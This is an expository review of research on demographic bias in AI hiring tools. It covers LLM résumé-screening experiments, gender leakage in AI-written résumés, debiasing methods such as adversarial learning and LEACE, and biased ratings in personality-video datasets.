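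| Group | Win rate against the unmarked résumé | Versions with a leadership position |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 7 of 10 |
| Caucasian | 60% | 3 of 10 |
| Malay | 59% | 0 of 10 |
| Indian | 58% | 1 of 10 |

The models largely agreed on this order. When the researchers ranked the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender for each model, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32, while Indian men and women both averaged about 6.6. These ranks make the bias look larger than it was, because they measure how consistently one group beat another rather than by how much. The gap between Chinese and Indian applicants was about 5 percentage points.

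The leadership positions may explain part of that gap. A Chinese man in the experiment might be captain of the basketball team or president of the Chinese chess club, whereas none of the Malay applicants' activities included a leadership position, and an employer could reasonably prefer applicants who had led a group. Tan and colleagues doubt that the markers' relevance to the job explains their results, because the order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. But leadership is useful in all of these occupations, so the similar order does not rule out an effect of the leadership positions.

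In another test, the researchers gave four models résumés that differed from the original only in a line listing the applicant's languages. The Chinese version won most often with all four models. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small and 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. Leadership positions cannot explain this result, but the usefulness of Mandarin might. Although the researchers had excluded jobs that required a particular language, about 74% of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer might still value an applicant who can speak Mandarin with customers.

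The 18 models also scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group received the top score for a job. If the markers made no difference, all 41 versions would tie and every group's rate would be 100%. The average rate was about 30%, with a gap of roughly 6 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. A model with exactly those figures would give the lowest group the top score about 0.8 times as often as the highest. Chinese men again had the best average rank and Malay women the worst. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups.

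This measure magnifies small differences, because a résumé that scores one point less than the best version counts as a failure. Most groups' average scores were within 1% of the model's overall average, or 0.7 points on a score of 70. That gap would matter little if applicants' qualifications varied widely, but it could decide who gets an interview when many applicants have nearly the same score.

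Asking the models to give reasons before deciding did not reliably change the gap between the highest and lowest groups. The average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the top-score rates, but the gap shrank in about as many models as it grew, and the researchers found no significant trend in any of their tests. An employer should not count on explanations to reduce bias, but this experiment is also poor evidence that they increase it.

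### The same language on every Sydney résumé

Chen and Xiao tested whether ethnicity would still leak when every résumé listed English as the applicant's only language. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. One version had no ethnic cues. The others suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, through descriptions of community work, activities and interests. The cues were explicit, moderate or faint.

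Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with faint cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. Random guesses among the five groups would be right 20% of the time, but a model could score lower because it could also answer that it could not tell.

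The overall figure of 75.7% depends on the mix of strong and faint cues that Chen and Xiao chose, and would have been much lower if every cue had been faint. Still, the result suggests that deleting the language line would not have hidden ethnicity in the Singapore résumés, which also mentioned mosques, temples and the Tamil Language Society. To hide those cues, software would have to delete whole passages about volunteering and activities.

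The models recognised the applicants' backgrounds but scored them almost identically. Chen and Xiao estimate that any effect common to the models was less than 0.13 points out of 100. If real applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a 0.13-point gap would produce an adverse impact ratio of about 0.98 in the top tenth.

However, the overall effect across nine models can be small because their preferences cancel out. The ranking of ethnic groups differed between models in this experiment, and an employer will probably use only one model. Chen and Xiao also asked the models for yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, but most models accepted every applicant, so there was little to compare.

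### When a model must choose

Chen and Xiao also had the models compare résumés in pairs, sometimes allowing ties and sometimes not. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons. Without that option, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first.

When forced to choose between two résumés, the models also tended to choose the one with an extra section. They chose a résumé with a section of neutral text over an unmarked one in about 65% of comparisons, and a résumé with a section containing ethnic cues in 59% to 63%. Chen and Xiao attribute this to a preference for more complete résumés. That would explain why the models chose résumés with any of the extra sections more than half the time, but not why they chose those with neutral text most often.

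The models appeared to discriminate severely when forced to choose between Anglo and other applicants, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, but the disparity disappeared when they could declare ties. Chen and Xiao call it spurious. Résumé order may not fully explain it, though. If every pair appears in both orders, a model that always picks the first résumé will select each applicant half the time, for a ratio of 1.0. A ratio of 0.39 suggests that something else favoured the Anglo résumés. That could be a weak ethnic preference or the quality of the writing, since there were only two passages for each combination of group and cue strength.

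A weak preference of this kind matters only if the employer's system acts on it. Suppose 60 applicants are tied for the last 20 interviews. The preference has no effect if the employer draws lots, but it could affect many of the 20 places if the employer asks the model to pick the better applicant in each pair.

Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so forced choice cannot explain the results from Singapore. Their models probably declared ties at very different rates. In the test where only the languages differed, the résumé listing Mandarin beat the unmarked one 51% of the time with Mistral Small and 89% of the time with GPT-5 mini. The Mistral Small result is what would happen if nearly every comparison were a tie.

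A model may also declare ties because it is bad at judging applicants. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine models pairs of equally qualified software engineers, for whom a tie was the right answer. Llama 3.3 70B declared a tie 96% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 95% of the time. In pairs for a range of jobs where one applicant had one more relevant qualification, Claude chose the better applicant about 90% of the time, but Llama did so only about half the time, mostly because it declared a tie. An audit that checked only equally qualified applicants would have missed this difference, and the two models would have seemed equally fair.

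### Does recognising a group change the outcome?

Experiments that leave names on the résumés can help answer this question, because names usually give the model a much clearer signal of race or gender than an anonymised résumé does. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name.

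The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women.

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, at 5.80 percentage points. Because it called back only about 25% of applicants, that gap meant men's callback rate was roughly 0.79 times women's, just below the four-fifths threshold.

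Castleman and colleagues also found that models tended to favour women and Black applicants. When awards or memberships stated the race and gender of equally qualified applicants, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of the relevant pairs, compared with 22% to 25% for Black men, Black women and White women. When only names indicated race and gender, the rates were 10% to 12% for all four groups.

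Other experiments found little effect from names. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias by race or ethnicity, or against Indian surnames associated with particular castes. But the order of the résumés significantly changed which one a model selected. Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only in the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Whether the models rated or ranked the applicants mattered about as much as the names did.

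So a model that identifies an applicant's group does not necessarily treat that person differently. The Singapore results also support this. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash both identified ethnicity with an F1 above 0.92, but the average gap between the highest and lowest groups was 3.7 percentage points for the first and 7.5 for the second. An employer who measured only leakage could not have told which model treated applicants more equally.

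The models in Singapore favoured Chinese and Caucasian men, whereas most recent models in the American experiments favoured women and Black applicants or showed no preference. This difference is harder to explain. Developers may have trained their models not to penalise Black or female names, but that training may not extend to someone who volunteers at a mosque in Singapore. Alternatively, the models may have treated Mandarin and leadership positions as qualifications. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving Malay and Chinese applicants the same positions, and by testing names as well as hobbies.

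The clues in synthetic résumés are also likely to be stronger than those in real ones. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical clues, and each of their marked résumés contains four kinds that mostly point to the same group. Many real applicants leave out their hobbies or list ones that reveal little, such as travel. Tan and colleagues therefore describe their results as measuring how models respond to obvious clues, not how much discrimination occurs in practice.

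Castleman and colleagues checked some of their results on real résumés posted to Reddit, after adjusting the qualifications. On average, the models chose the better applicant 9 percentage points less often than with synthetic résumés, and they declared more ties between equally qualified applicants. This is some evidence that synthetic tests overstate how well models judge applicants, but it does not show whether subtle ethnic cues in real résumés affect the models' decisions.

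### How a language model adds clues when it writes the résumé

Researchers chose which clues to include in the Singapore and Sydney experiments, but in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) studied unplanned ones. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company. Each profile described a person's skills, experience and preferences but not their gender or ethnicity. They paired every profile with 40 names, half German and half Turkish, with equal numbers of men's and women's names. Language models then wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations.

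The résumés for Daniel Kuhn and Daniela Kuhn, for example, were therefore based on identical information. Any systematic difference between the men's and women's résumés came from how the model responded to the names.

The researchers anonymised the résumés by deleting names and contact details and neutralising gendered job titles. They changed "Beraterin", the word for a female consultant, to "Berater", and replaced both "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau", the male and female words for a specialist, with "Fach-mann/-frau". They then trained a probe on word frequencies and tested it on résumés based on profiles outside its training data.

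| Model that wrote the résumés | AUROC for gender | AUROC for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |

The most revealing word was "Fachkraft", another German word for a specialist. It applies equally to men and women, but all three models used it more for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to write "Fachmann" instead, while Gemini often wrote "Profi", short for "professional". A likely reason is that "Fachfrau" is less common than "Fachmann", so the models use the neutral word for women.

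The anonymising software merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" into "Fach-mann/-frau" but left "Fachkraft" alone because it was already neutral. After anonymisation, a résumé with "Fach-mann/-frau" was still more likely to be a man's, and one with "Fachkraft" was more likely to be a woman's.

If an employer trained a screening model on past ratings of AI-written résumés and those ratings penalised women, an AUROC of 0.90 would let the model reproduce about half of the penalty, under the assumptions used earlier for HireVue's transcripts. But an off-the-shelf language model might not associate "Fachkraft" with women, since the word does not indicate gender. Leininger and colleagues did not test any screening models, so they cannot say whether this leakage would affect who gets hired.

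The low figures for ethnicity do not rule out leakage. Leininger and colleagues used a deliberately simple probe, which considered only single words, ignored those in fewer than ten résumés, and used as few of the rest as it could without losing much accuracy. The writing models sometimes added "Türkisch (Muttersprache)" (Turkish, mother tongue). This would be too rare to raise the AUROC much, but any language model that read it could infer that applicant's background without special training.

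An employer could remove the known clue to gender by replacing "Fachkraft", "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" with a single term. The probe used only about five to seven words on average for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, so a short list of replacements might remove much of the leakage, although a new probe might then find other words that reveal gender.

It may be easier to stop the writing model from adding such clues in the first place. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names and other direct identifiers out of the prompt. They can add their names to the finished résumé, and an employer's software can then delete them without leaving behind wording that the names influenced. A woman who asks for help with an old résumé would also need to remove words such as "Beraterin", which reveal her gender even without her name.

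## Adversarial removal of demographic information from text

Someone has to notice that "Fachkraft" reveals gender before they can replace it. Adversarial learning doesn't need a list of such words, and in one of the FairCVtest experiments it removed most of the gender gap from the shortlist. But experiments on tweets have shown that the second network, which is trained to predict the protected attribute, can fail even when the main model's representation of the text still contains that information.

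### Training against an adversary

The system has three parts. An encoder turns a text into an embedding. A task predictor uses the embedding to predict what the employer wants to know, such as an interview rating. An adversary uses the same embedding to guess a protected attribute, such as gender. Both predictors have a loss, a number that grows as their predictions get worse. The adversary learns to reduce its own loss, while the encoder and the task predictor learn to reduce

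task loss − λ × adversary's loss

Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. The engineer chooses the weight λ (lambda).

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a number in the network rose slightly. Training moves each number in the direction that reduces the loss. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets all three parts train at once. On the way forward, the layer passes the embedding to the adversary unchanged. On the way back, the adversary updates as usual, but the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes in the direction that increases the adversary's loss.

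Suppose that raising one number in the embedding would reduce the task loss at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3. Both gradients would then raise the number, but the reversal makes the adversary's gradient lower it instead, with a strength of 0.3λ. If λ is 1, the task's upward push of 0.5 is stronger and the number still rises. If λ is 2, the downward push is 0.6, so the number falls, which hides some of the attribute but makes the task harder. At λ = 0, nothing protects the attribute, and if λ is very high, the encoder may discard so much information that the task predictor cannot learn. The method also works on video, with an encoder for faces and voices.

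### What an adversary missed in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on tweets because they knew of no suitable public hiring data. One set had 166,000 training tweets labelled by race. A program assigned the labels based on the author's location and the words in the tweet, so "race" here roughly means whether a tweet resembled African-American or Standard American English. The other had 160,000 training tweets by a few hundred people whose gender and age group were known.

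The researchers trained the encoder to help predict either whether a tweet was happy or sad, based on emojis they had removed from the text, or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that knowing the writer's race, gender or age would not help with either task, but the encoder picked up this information anyway. The table gives the accuracy of a probe trained to predict these attributes from the finished embeddings, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

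| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy without / with adversary | Task accuracy without / with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% / 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% / 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% / 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% / 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

During training, the adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case, which is about chance, but a new probe with the same design, trained on the same tweets, did better every time. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe for race in the sentiment model reached 59.7%, compared with 56.0% in the table. The adversary had removed some information about race, but very little about gender.

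The harm the remaining leakage could do depends on how it is distributed across authors. If no probe could do better than 56%, then by the derivation for FairCVtest, between 1.4% and 12% of a penalty would get through. The share would be 1.4% if every author is slightly recognisable, and 12% if 12% of authors are recognisable with certainty and the rest not at all.

### Why an adversary can fail when the information is still there

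An adversary has to learn from an embedding that keeps changing. For example, one number in the embedding might be +1 for Black authors and −1 for white authors. Once the adversary has learned this rule, the encoder can make its predictions wrong by swapping the signs. If the encoder swaps them again each time the adversary relearns the rule, the adversary's accuracy could average about 50%, even though the number reveals every author's race at every step. A probe trained afterwards can learn the rule more easily because the embedding no longer changes.

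Elazar and Goldberg did not establish whether anything like this had happened, but they ruled out another explanation, that the encoder had only memorised how to hide the attributes of its training tweets. In that case, a probe should have failed on those tweets, but probes identified the attributes correctly between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time.

Rare words were part of the problem. Tweets whose race label the probes consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed, and an encoder has few chances to adjust how it treats a rare word. But deleting rare words would not have been enough, because most of the leakage came from the part of the encoder that combines words into a sentence. When the researchers joined that part of a leaky encoder to the word embeddings of a well-protected one, a probe was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the opposite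 combination.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the adversary. Making it larger did not reduce the leakage of race from the sentiment model, and raising λ to 5 left that model predicting sentiment no better than chance. Training against five adversaries at once worked better and lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.8%. With ten, the model could not learn the main task. No setting worked best for every task and attribute, and none removed all the leakage.

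The results were worse when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, as gender and ratings are when raters penalise women. The probe's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one, 70.8% with two and 58.6% with five, so adding an adversary can increase leakage. An engineer who looked only at the adversary's score could not detect the increase.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

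Later researchers have mostly tested removal methods on a dataset closer to hiring. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They deleted the opening sentence, which named the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. Recruiting software needs to do something similar when it searches online profiles for candidates.

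The researchers measured bias by the gap in true positive rates, the difference between the shares of women and men in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places there. A classifier based on individual words recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier recognised. If a later stage of recruitment missed people at the same rates, women's share would fall to about 9%.

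Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" reduced the gaps between men and women and hardly affected accuracy. But gender was still predictable with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy in a sample with equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. The classifiers also still did worse on women in occupations with few women, and on men in occupations with few men. With pronouns removed, one neural network gave more weight to the word "women".

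This network gave even more weight to "she" in new biographies, although the word never appeared in its training data. Its word embeddings came from other text, so it could treat "she" like related words that were in the training data. An employer who removes pronouns from the training data therefore has to remove them from new applications too.

### Removing one direction after another

Concept erasure edits the embeddings after the encoder has been trained, so it does not train two networks against each other. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which begins by training a linear probe to predict gender from a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. The probe's weights define a direction, and the method removes that direction from every embedding with the same subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word embeddings.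 The probe can then no longer predict gender, because its weighted sum is zero for everyone. Other directions may still reveal gender, so the method trains a new probe on the edited embeddings, removes its direction too, and repeats this until new probes do no better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues used words associated with men or women to compare this with the earlier approach, which took the direction from pairs such as "she" and "he". After they removed ten directions based on hand-picked pairs, a linear probe still classified 80.7% of the words correctly. Its accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of their own method and 49.3% after 35. However, a small neural network, which can combine the numbers representing each word in more complicated ways, still classified 85.0% correctly.

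For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on 768-dimensional BERT embeddings. The typical gap in true positive rates fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, although the biographies still contained names and pronouns. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some of that loss was probably avoidable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection protected word embeddings from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds, and distorted other relationships between words less. The number of rounds is also not a reliable measure of how many dimensions gender occupies, according to *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026).

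### What LEACE guarantees

One projection can be enough because a linear probe's average score for a group is the score it would give the group's average embedding. If women and men have the same average embedding, every linear probe gives both groups the same average score. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, proves that in this case no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than giving everyone the same guess, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. It also proves that some linear probe can do better if the averages differ.

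The method, also called LEACE (for least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

x′ = x − W⁺PW (x − μ)

Here x is a person's embedding, x′ is the edited version and μ is the average embedding. W rescales the embeddings so they vary equally in every direction, P isolates the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, the edit removes one dimension.

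A small example shows how much can remain. Each of these four people has an embedding of two numbers.

| Person | Before | After LEACE | First number squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | 9 |
| Woman B | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 9 |
| Man A | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Man B | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Before the edit, a classifier can identify everyone's gender from the second number. Afterwards, both groups have an average embedding of (0, 0). A logistic regression trained on the edited embeddings gives everyone a 50% chance of being a woman, and any weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUROC of 0.5. But a nonlinear probe can still identify everyone correctly by squaring the first number.

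Even linear scores can treat the groups differently after this edit. If an employer uses the first number as a score and hires the top scorer, that person is a woman, whether the number's weight is positive or negative. Men and women have the same average score, but the women's scores are more spread out, so only women reach a high cutoff. The same problem can arise in systems like HireVue's, whose ridge regression is also a weighted sum. Applying LEACE to all of its inputs would give men and women the same average score in the data used to fit the edit, but it would not guarantee an adverse impact ratio of 1.0.

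On the biographies, LEACE reduced the typical gap in true positive rates from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 15.8 points. A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages of men and women overall but not within each occupation, such as among surgeons, so a refitted classifier can still use the gender differences that remain there. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round of their method on people from a single occupation, which may be why their gap stayed low after they retrained the classifier.

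### The cost when gender and the target are related

Suppose that 40% of the men and 20% of the women who apply for a job would succeed in it. If a score contains no information about gender, any cutoff must select men and women at the same rate. At a rate of 30%, at least 10 of every 100 men would be wrongly rejected and at least 10 of every 100 women wrongly accepted. At 20%, there need be no mistakes about the women, but at least 20 of every 100 men are wrongly rejected. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general rule:

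men's error rate + women's error rate ≥ difference between the groups' true success rates

At least one group's error rate must therefore be at least half the difference, in this case 10%. A better encoder, adversary or projection cannot avoid this minimum, because it follows from the equal selection rates. The minimum applies to the total error rate, not to the increase in errors, so a poor model whose error rate is already higher may lose little accuracy.

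Removing gender appears to reduce accuracy when predictions are compared with the biased scores in FairCVtest, even though it doesn't reduce accuracy measured against true merit, because what counts as an error depends on the labels.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related drawback in chest X-rays. They wanted embeddings that reveal whether a patient has a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has a chest tube, which is used to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After the researchers used LEACE to remove information about the tube, a linear model's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, a probe could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. The researchers proved that when the attribute and the target are correlated,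 an edit that equalises the attribute groups' overall averages must either destroy the linear information about the target or leave some about the attribute among people with the same target value.

Their alternative removes the attribute separately within each diagnosis. This raised the linear model's AUROC to 0.865, with about the same leakage within diagnoses. In hiring, the equivalent would be hiding gender among highly rated applicants and, separately, among poorly rated ones. That would preserve any gender difference in who received high ratings, which is sensible if the ratings are fair. If the raters penalised women, it would preserve that penalty too.

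### Recent attempts at complete removal

He and colleagues also tested LEACE on about 160,000 photographs of faces, using four modern image encoders and attributes such as smiling. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, and small neural networks between 0.863 and 0.903. A vendor could therefore truthfully report an AUROC of 0.5 for embeddings that still reveal most of what they revealed before the edit.

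Researchers have therefore tried to remove nonlinear information too. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) first tried to recover demographic information from embeddings that earlier methods had edited. On the biographies and two sets of tweets, nonlinear probes beat guessing by 8 to 14 percentage points even after the best of these methods. Their method, Obliviator, edits embeddings in small steps, each reducing a measure of statistical dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships. It brought the accuracy of several nonlinear probes close to guessing.

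Obliviator preserved more information about occupations in embeddings from Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B than in those from BERT and GPT-2. When occupation labels were available during the edit, it hid gender in DeepSeek's embeddings with only a mild loss of accuracy. So part of the loss seen with older models came from how they mixed gender with occupation, rather than from any necessary link between the two. The trade-off between hiding demographic information and preserving useful information became worse when the researchers skewed the training data so that race and sentiment were correlated. Hiring data with biased ratings are skewed in this way, and the labels used to decide what to preserve would themselves be biased.

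In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder without task labels. It produces an edited embedding from which a second network, if told the person's gender, can reconstruct the original. The edited embedding must therefore keep all the other information, while a penalty discourages it from depending on gender. They report a better trade-off than Obliviator's on the biographies. They also prove that if reconstruction were perfect and the edited embedding were completely independent of gender, no probe could recover gender from it. But the proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, and training on a finite sample does not guarantee perfect reconstruction or complete independence.

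In practice, the evidence that these methods work is still that particular probes failed to recover the attribute. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect an attribute from every nonlinear probe without damaging the embedding, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They note that, in the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which no feasible probe would find. An attribute is unlikely to be hidden this way in ordinary résumés, and a scoring model could not use information hidden so well. A more useful check for an employer is to train a probe at least as powerful as the scoring model from scratch on the edited embeddings, then test it on new applicants, both overall and among applicants with similar ratings.

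The language models in these experiments are small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters. Employers who send résumés to a commercial chatbot also cannot edit its embeddings, although researchers with access to a model's internals can edit its activations while it runs. Gender gaps persist in language models that predict occupations directly. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama 3.1 had a typical gap in true positive rates of 28.5 percentage points on a smaller version of the biographies dataset. Four existing debiasing methods left the gap between 25.9 and 30.4 points, though the paper's own method did better. Some of the gap may be noise, because a small sample contains few men or women in some occupations. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), changing only the first name in a biography made a model fail more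 often to recognise pastors with strongly feminine names and dietitians with masculine ones.

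## Ratings of short personality videos: data balancing and its limits

Data balancing changes the examples a model learns from, while adversarial learning and concept erasure change what its embeddings reveal about people. Researchers have tried data balancing on First Impressions, a public collection of 10,000 clips, each about 15 seconds long, from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. HireVue probably used this collection in its 2019 study of first impressions.

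Crowd workers watched the clips in pairs and chose which person seemed friendlier, more organised and so on. The questions covered five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The workers also chose which person they would rather invite to an interview. The creators of the collection then used a statistical model to turn about 345,000 comparisons into scores:

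P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, the model predicts that a worker will choose A about 62% of the time. The creators used the model to find the scores that best fit all the choices, then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Researchers call the trait scores "apparent personality" because they measure the impression someone makes on strangers.

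These impressions depend more on images than on words, because raters have little besides appearance to judge in fifteen seconds of talk on an arbitrary topic. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention*, predicted the trait scores with a correlation of 0.70 from images alone, 0.45 from sound and 0.26 from words. But in the 733 mock interviews, words were the best predictor of hireability and faces the worst.

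However, some of the images' advantage may come from data leakage. *Unsupervised Multimodal Learning* points out that clips of the same person can appear in both the original training and test sets.

### Who received higher ratings

*Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2021) compared the ratings by perceived gender and ethnicity. The table covers the interview question, for pairs with one person from each group. The last column does not add up to 100% because some pairs had tied final scores.

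| Groups compared | Workers' choices | Higher final score |
|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 51.8% / 48.2% | 53.6% / 44.7% |
| White / Black | 53.0% / 47.0% | 56.8% / 41.4% |
| Asian / Black | 53.3% / 46.7% | 60.9% / 37.2% |
| Asian / white | 50.9% / 49.1% | 49.8% / 48.3% |

The difference in interview scores between white and Black people was mostly among women. White women scored higher than Black women in 60.5% of pairs, while white men scored higher than Black men in 51.3%.

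The researchers also used software to estimate the age and attractiveness of the white speakers, and compared people of the same gender. Workers tended to choose the more attractive person, especially when both were women. On most questions they favoured older men over younger men, but younger women over older women. An audit that compared older and younger people without separating them by gender could therefore miss a penalty on older women.

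Jacques Junior and colleagues warn that converting choices into scores may magnify bias, since most of the gaps are wider in the last column. But the conversion may only have removed noise. Each clip appeared in about 69 comparisons on average, so its score is much less subject to chance than a single choice is, and a small difference between groups shows more clearly. In the same way, a slightly better football team wins only a little over half its matches against a rival but finishes above it in the league in most seasons. If the percentages are translated into distances on a bell curve, the gender gap grew by a similar factor, between 2.4 and 3.0, on all five questions where women led, which is what averaging out noise would produce.

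Small percentages can still matter to applicants. If interview scores follow bell curves of equal width, white people score on average about 0.28 standard deviations higher than Black people. An employer who invited the top tenth by these scores would invite Black people at about 0.6 times the rate of white people.

The data cannot show how much of this gap is prejudice, because nobody measured how well the speakers would do a job, and some groups may have made livelier videos. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) adds that understanding the biases better would require information about the annotators. But a model trained on the scores will learn the gap whatever its cause, and impressions of a YouTube clip are weak evidence of ability. Jacques Junior and colleagues conclude that automatic personality perception is not ready for use in job interviews.

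### Trained raters and structured questions

Better ratings might solve part of the problem. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, August 2026) presents 3,876 videos from 646 Americans who had applied for a fictitious management traineeship. Each answered two general questions and four that targeted particular traits. To reveal conscientiousness, one question asked about times when their workspace was disorganised. At least three raters with nine hours of training judged each person's personality, and at least two professional recruiters judged their competencies and overall interview performance.

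The ratings were still associated with gender and education. When the researchers analysed gender, age, education and ethnicity together, gender accounted for 2.4% of the variation in interview performance that the other characteristics left unexplained. The figure for education was 4.3%. For two groups of equal size, the gender figure corresponds to a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations, slightly more than the gap between white and Black people in First Impressions. Ethnicity had no significant association with interview performance, but with only 73 Black and 30 Asian participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

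Gender accounted for 17.7% of the variation in ratings of emotionality and 13.2% of the variation in participants' descriptions of themselves, so the raters may largely have noticed a real difference rather than made an error. The association between education and conscientiousness looks more like rater error. Education accounted for 4.7% of the variation in conscientiousness ratings made after the general questions, but for none in the participants' own questionnaires.

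The question about disorganised workspaces reduced that 4.7% to a statistically insignificant 0.8%. The association between gender and agreeableness fell from 2.4% to 0.3% when raters judged the answer to a question about annoying people. Asking for relevant evidence seems to make raters rely less on assumptions. But it did little for honesty and humility, where the association with gender only fell from 3.5% to 2.9%.

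The recruiters' ratings of interview performance were also the least reliable, at 0.38 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.53 to 0.82 for the personality traits. An employer would probably care most about interview performance, so better training for recruiters may help more than a more sophisticated model.

### Balancing and adversarial learning on the same clips

In *Mitigating Biases in Multimodal Personality Assessment* (2020), Shen Yan, Di Huang and Mohammad Soleymani trained models on sound and images from First Impressions, then tried to reduce bias with data balancing and adversarial learning. According to a summary by Jacques Junior and colleagues, the study found that the pattern of bias differed between modalities and that combining them introduced additional bias. One possible reason is that sound and images together identify a person's group more reliably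 than either does alone.

Yan and colleagues measured fairness by demographic parity, which compares the model's predictions for different groups, and equal accuracy, which compares its errors. On both measures, zero means no difference. *MAG-BERT-ARL for Fair Automated Video Interview Assessment* (Putra, Azizah and colleagues, 2024) lists Yan and colleagues' 2020 results as 0.002 for demographic parity, 0.001 for equal accuracy and 0.92 for accuracy. With only one set of figures, it does not show whether balancing or adversarial learning worked better.

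Equal accuracy for women and men does not protect against biased ratings, because a model that perfectly reproduced a penalty against women in those ratings would have no errors for either gender. A test for demographic parity would reveal the penalty.

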